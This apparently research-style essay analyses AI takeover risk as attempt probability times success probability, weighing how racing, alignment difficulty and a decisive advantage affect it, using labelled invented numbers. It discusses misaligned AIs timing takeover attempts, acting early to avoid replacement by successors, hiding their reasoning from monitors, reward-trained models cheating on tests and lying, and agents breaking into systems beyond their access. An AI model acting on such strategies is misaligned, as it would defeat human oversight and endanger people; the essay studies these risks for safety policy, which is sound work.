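The formula risk = U × D still holds when one decision affects both factors, but the calculation has to account for both changes. The following table uses invented numbers for a country deciding whether to automate its army.

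| Invented case | U | D | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automated army | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Automated army, AI more willing to try | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Automated army, AI waits until it is ready | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.12 |

In the second row, the army raises the risk by 14 percentage points. The higher U would have added 5 points by itself, and the higher D would have added 6. The other 3 come from the combination, so they are neither purely upstream nor purely downstream. If ΔU and ΔD are the changes in U and D, the general formula is:

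change in risk = (ΔU × D) + (U × ΔD) + (ΔU × ΔD)

The third row shows that U and D can also move in opposite directions. An AI that expects to control an army soon has a reason to wait, and people may discover or replace it in the meantime. So fewer AIs attempt a takeover, but those that do are more likely to succeed. In this example, the army still raises the total risk from 10 to 12 percent.

The connection between U and D also means that multiplying separate estimates of them can understate the risk. Suppose the world is equally likely to be friendly, with a U of 0.1 and a D of 0.2, or hostile, with a U of 0.5 and a D of 0.8. Multiplying the average U by the average D gives 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 percent. But the risk is 2 percent in the friendly world and 40 percent in the hostile one, which averages to 21 percent. The simple average of D is too low because five out of six attempts happen in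 the hostile world, where they are more likely to succeed.

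## Does a fast takeover make conflict irrelevant only downstream?

If every takeover attempt is certain to succeed, D is 1 and the formula risk = U × D becomes risk = U. Human conflict then cannot make an attempt more likely to succeed, but any increase it causes in the chance of an attempt raises the total risk by the same amount.

### The weight of U when success is certain

If D stays fixed, a change in U changes the risk by D times that amount. Upstream effects are therefore largest when D is at its maximum of 1, which is also when downstream effects disappear.

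The same applies to anything that lowers U. Rendall and colleagues write that people's only chance to stop a superintelligence determined to thwart them would come before it became superintelligent. A government that expected to beat a rogue AI half the time might sensibly split its efforts between prevention and defence. If it expected to lose every time, defence would achieve nothing, and each point it took off U would be worth twice as much as in the first case.

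However, the formula shows only how much a change in U would matter. It doesn't show that conflict changes U. Conflict might not change U if alignment is very easy or very hard, or if one developer is so far ahead that no rival puts pressure on it.

### If alignment is easy

If almost any way of training an AI produced a system that did what people wanted, a developer could skip its safety work and lose nothing. Some researchers have moved towards the view that alignment is this easy. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut an estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. One reason for optimism is that language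 models learn from human writing, so they pick up a good understanding of human values early in training.

In the racing model, alignment is easy when µ is high, because being safe then sets a team back only slightly. If two teams are bitter enemies and µ is 10, the risk of disaster is zero when neither team knows anything about capabilities, and about 1.3 percent when each knows only its own capability.

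Haste is harmless only if alignment is easy for careless developers as well as careful ones. Garriga-Alonso thinks alignment is easier than expected because people can fail at it many times and learn from their mistakes, but developers in a race may not stop to learn. Garriga-Alonso also assumes that no new model will gain a decisive strategic advantage, because new models need so much capital, improve slowly during training and have so far been only a little better than the ones before. If that is right, a misaligned AI would probably be beatable, and human conflict could still matter downstream. The argument therefore can't show that conflict is irrelevant both before and after dangerous systems are built.

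Easy alignment would not make rivalry harmless, either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a gradual takeover by aligned AI, in which competition pushes people to hand over more and more decisions until they no longer control the overall result, even though each system does what its users intend. U excludes this danger because no system is misaligned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that even if the first AGI is safe enough, a more powerful successor might not be.

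### If alignment is very hard

If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a careful developer may fail as surely as a careless one. It is then tempting to conclude that rivalry makes no difference upstream. This overlooks the difference between how people build a system and whether they build it at all:

U = chance that somebody builds the system × chance that the system, once built, attempts a takeover

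Careful work can lower only the chance that the finished system attempts a takeover. Suppose that chance is 90 percent however careful the developer is. If somebody is certain to build the system, U is 90 percent, and a race that makes every developer less careful doesn't change it. But if governments could agree on a ban that reduced the chance of anyone building the system to 30 percent, U would fall to 27 percent. A rivalry that prevented the ban would leave U 63 percentage points higher, even if it made no developer less careful.

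Soares's view is close to this. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, recommends a course called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 so that people have time to make it safe. The blogger thezvi quotes Soares's reaction in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Soares called the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future anyone had spelled out, but doubted that it would work as written, because people working with AIs on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. Soares thought the attempt might still produce evidence that persuaded leaders to shut development down, which "has a shot". On this view, slow and careful development is useful mainly because it might persuade people to stop.

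The scenario expresses sympathy for a shutdown but doesn't recommend one, on the grounds that such an agreement would probably be unstable and hard to get governments to accept. A ten-year ban reduces the risk for ten years, but the next superintelligence is then just as dangerous as before unless researchers have learned something in the meantime. If alignment takes several generations of researchers, as MIRI thinks it could, the ban has to last that long.

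In one version of the hard case, conflict is irrelevant upstream too, because care is useless and somebody is certain to build the system even in a peaceful world. Perhaps a company hides its project, or a government wants the wealth and does not believe the warnings. This position is consistent, but it assumes that friendly governments with every reason to stop a project, and no rival to fear, would still fail to stop it. People who think alignment is nearly impossible do not have to accept that assumption, and Yudkowsky and Soares clearly don't.

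### If one developer is far ahead

In the racing model, a leader with a large enough advantage takes every precaution, however much the teams hate one another, so their conflict does not make the winner any less careful.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this some support. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Players also reacted to their opponents' earlier choices, so their attitudes to risk did not fully explain their behaviour. Heads of government might behave differently from people playing a game. But if real developers behave this way, a large lead makes the leader more cautious and its followers more reckless. The leader's caution then protects the world only until a follower catches up, unless the leader uses its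 position to stop the others.

A leader may also feel pressure from rivals that do not exist yet, and even a secure lead may not relieve that pressure if officials doubt it is secure. Shulman told Patel that the United States and its allies might put all their top developers under common safety rules and still set the standard too low, because officials could cite the threat of being overtaken later.

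Researchers plan for much smaller leads than this case requires, and a developer with such a lead still has to watch its competitors. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, assumes that a leading company would have two to nine months to spend on safety, and that strong action by the US government could secure one to three years. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* plans for a responsible leading company that is willing to slow down for several months.

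### Attempts that are fast but can fail

The downstream half of the thesis, that human conflict cannot affect the result of a fast attempt, also has exceptions, because speed alone doesn't guarantee success. An AI might carry out its whole plan within two days, before governments could meet, and still lose because the plan contained a mistake or because people had already prepared defences that didn't depend on governments meeting.

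Governments could agree in advance, for example, that data-centre operators will cut the power whenever a certain alarm sounds, and could practise this together, so that the plan would work in minutes. Hostile governments are less likely to agree on such a plan, since each may suspect that the other will raise a false alarm to shut down its rival's computers. Conflict before a takeover attempt could therefore decide the outcome, even if the attempt is too fast for governments to quarrel while it happens.

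The size of the AI's advantage also depends on how capable its opponents are. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a decisive advantage may require a large lead. A state whose AI had reached level 30 on some scale of ability might dominate a rival at level 15, but not one at level 29. Similarly, a misaligned AI that could easily defeat people with no AI might struggle against people helped by trustworthy systems only slightly weaker than itself.

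Rivalry might help this defence, because close competition makes it more likely that several strong systems exist when one of them rebels. But it might also weaken the defence, because the systems' owners may refuse to pool them, and hurried developers may have built systems that would side with the rebel.

### An AI that cannot wait

A misaligned AI might be sure of winning if it had two years to prepare, but it may not have that long. Shulman suggests that AIs could compete over when a takeover happens, because some would rather act early than let a later generation replace them. An AI in this position may have to attempt a takeover while still too weak to beat a united humanity.

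Racing shortens the time an AI can wait before a newer model replaces it. If racing doubles the speed of progress, as in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, an AI that would have been the newest model for twelve months has only six. Suppose its chance of success would be 60 percent after twelve months but 30 percent after six. Racing then lowers D by forcing the AI to act sooner, although divisions among the people it faces may raise D again. U may rise, because an AI that will soon lose its position anyway has less to lose by trying.

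Some AIs would have little reason to rush a takeover attempt. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 designs its successor to have goals that suit Agent-4, so it loses little by being replaced. But if early systems can't do this, the first attempts may come from AIs that people can defeat, years before anyone builds one too capable to stop. Human conflict would matter downstream in those early attempts. A failed attempt might also persuade governments to prevent later ones.

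### Conflict that came earlier

Earlier conflict can also make a takeover fast. In Shulman's scenario of automated armies, the takeover could be immediate. Whether the countries were friends or enemies would no longer matter once the armies stopped obeying orders, but it would have mattered a great deal in the years when the countries were deciding whether to build them. Timing the takeover from the first disobeyed order would make human conflict seem irrelevant, even though rivalry had supplied the weapons.

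This exception applies only if the AI needs what people give it. A lack of automated armies would only slightly delay an AI that could build its own tools, as MIRI expects a superintelligence to do.

### The cases side by side

The following table combines these cases, using invented numbers. In each cell, the first figure is for a peaceful world and the second is for one with intense rivalry. D is 1 in both worlds if the AI has a decisive advantage, and otherwise 0.4 in peace and 0.6 in rivalry.

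| Alignment | U | Risk if the advantage is decisive | Risk if it is not decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% → 2% | 2% → 2% | 0.8% → 1.2% |
| Intermediate (care helps a lot) | 10% → 40% | 10% → 40% | 4% → 24% |
| Hard, but peace allows a ban | 27% → 90% | 27% → 90% | 11% → 54% |
| Hard, and somebody builds it anyway | 90% → 90% | 90% → 90% | 36% → 54% |

When the AI has a decisive advantage, conflict makes no difference to the risk if alignment is easy, or if alignment is hard and somebody is bound to build the system. Otherwise it makes a large difference, all of it upstream. If alignment is of intermediate difficulty, conflict adds 30 percentage points to the risk when the AI's advantage is decisive and 20 when it is not. The increase is smaller without a decisive advantage, even though conflict then raises both U and D, because people defeat some of the extra takeover attempts, whereas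 they can defeat none when the advantage is decisive.

The bottom row shows the reverse case. If alignment is hopeless and a ban is impossible, conflict can matter only downstream, and only if people have a chance of winning. So someone with this view should care about human unity only to the extent that they doubt the AI's advantage would be decisive.

A developer with no close rivals would be as careful in the rivalrous world as in the peaceful one, so U would stay at 10 percent in the intermediate row. Conflict would then add nothing to the risk from an AI with a decisive advantage and 2 percentage points to the risk from a beatable one.

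Conflict can also change which column applies. Suppose alignment is intermediate and an AI would gain a decisive advantage only if rival countries built automated armies for it. The risk is then 4 percent under peace and 40 percent under rivalry. This 36-point increase is larger than the increase within either column of the same row, so a comparison that takes the AI's advantage as given may miss much of conflict's effect.

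### Why a fast takeoff is different

A fast takeover leaves little time to resist an AI that is trying to seize control, while a fast takeoff leaves little time to correct mistakes before an AI becomes capable of trying. A developer that finds a flaw in its training methods when the dangerous system is five years away can start again, but if the system is five weeks away, it may have to stop completely or hope that the flaw doesn't matter. People often call both takeoffs and takeovers "fast", and then apply a conclusion about one to the other.

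Much of the optimism about alignment assumes there will be time for such corrections. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic quoted in Transformer, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. A fast takeoff would leave time for fewer steps. It therefore mainly affects U, and is no reason to think conflict is irrelevant upstream. If anything, it makes the ability to pause more valuable, and rivals who distrust each other find it hard to pause.

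Conflict can also determine how fast the takeoff is. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives estimates by Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, of what would happen under several American strategies, each starting in early 2029. The takeoff here runs from AI that can fully automate coding to AI capable of a takeover.

| Strategy | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover |
|---|---|---|
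| Race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% |
| Leading company spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% |
| Sabotage China and spend the longer lead on safety | About 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| Slow down under a verified international deal | About 6 years | 72% |

Lifland expects the deal to cut the chance of a misaligned takeover from 75 percent to 28 percent. These are one person's judgements, and Lifland helped write the plan that does best. Lifland was "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but confident that the deal was substantially better than the three alternatives in the table.

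Sabotage is a form of conflict, yet in these estimates it does better than racing because it gives the leader more time. According to the scenario, it also carries a high risk of war, and a government might carry out the sabotage and then never slow down. Compared with racing, the strategy in which a company uses up part of its lead lengthens the takeoff by only about five weeks but raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 15 percentage points. Lifland evidently thinks that how developers use their time matters as well as how much they have.

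### How hard alignment looked in 2026

The evidence from 2026 shows both real progress and serious gaps. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that models are becoming more aligned on several measures as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which its author first wrote for colleagues at Anthropic, judges most current language models to be pretty well aligned. *Alignment is not solved* argues that the problem increasingly looks solvable, although several earlier models trained heavily with rewards cheated on tests or frequently lied.

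*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also reports that one of the company's main safety tools, reading the reasoning that models write out before they act, is getting weaker. Newer models can do more without writing anything down and are better at manipulating their own reasoning. Their reasoning is also increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise those messages in training, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

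The Hugging Face incident illustrates how uneven alignment can be. According to Pachocki, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but broke into systems they were not supposed to access. A hurried developer will find and close fewer such gaps than a careful one.

This evidence counts against alignment being so easy that haste does no harm. If it were that easy, OpenAI's chief scientist would have no reason to say that developers cannot responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Transformer quotes Greenblatt as writing that the risk seemed "very elastic to how much people try", as the intermediate row assumes. Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk run from 7 percent, with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, to 75 percent with almost no effort. Conflict could account for only part of that gap, since people may also fail to try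 because they don't believe in the danger or don't want to pay for safety.

Telling intermediate alignment from hard alignment is much harder. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that researchers can test their methods reliably only on models weaker than humans. Misalignment in such models is often easy to catch, because they state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Methods that work on them may fail on a system that is better at hiding things than its testers are at finding them. Leike has likewise said that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode".

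AI may do much of the remaining research, but this has the same limitation. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents working as researchers reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced people. Existing tests can measure all ten, and the paper cautions that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to check. It also did not test whether the improvements survive a lot of further training on other tasks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think there can be no decisive evidence about how hard alignment is until sufficiently capable systems exist.

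The 2026 evidence therefore favours the intermediate row for systems of roughly human ability and leaves both the intermediate and hard rows open for superintelligence. It provides very little information about whether an AI's advantage would be decisive. People disagree deeply about this. Timothy B. Lee, a critic of *AI 2040* whom thezvi quotes, described "an epistemic chasm" between those who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and those who don't.

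Someone who is unsure how hard alignment is, or whether a ban is possible, can still reach a conclusion about conflict. For example, they might think alignment has a 20 percent chance of being easy, a 50 percent chance of being intermediate and a 30 percent chance of being hard, and that a ban would be possible in half of the hard cases. With the invented risks in the table, rivalry would then add an average of about 24 percentage points to the risk if the AI's advantage is decisive, and about 19 points if it is not.
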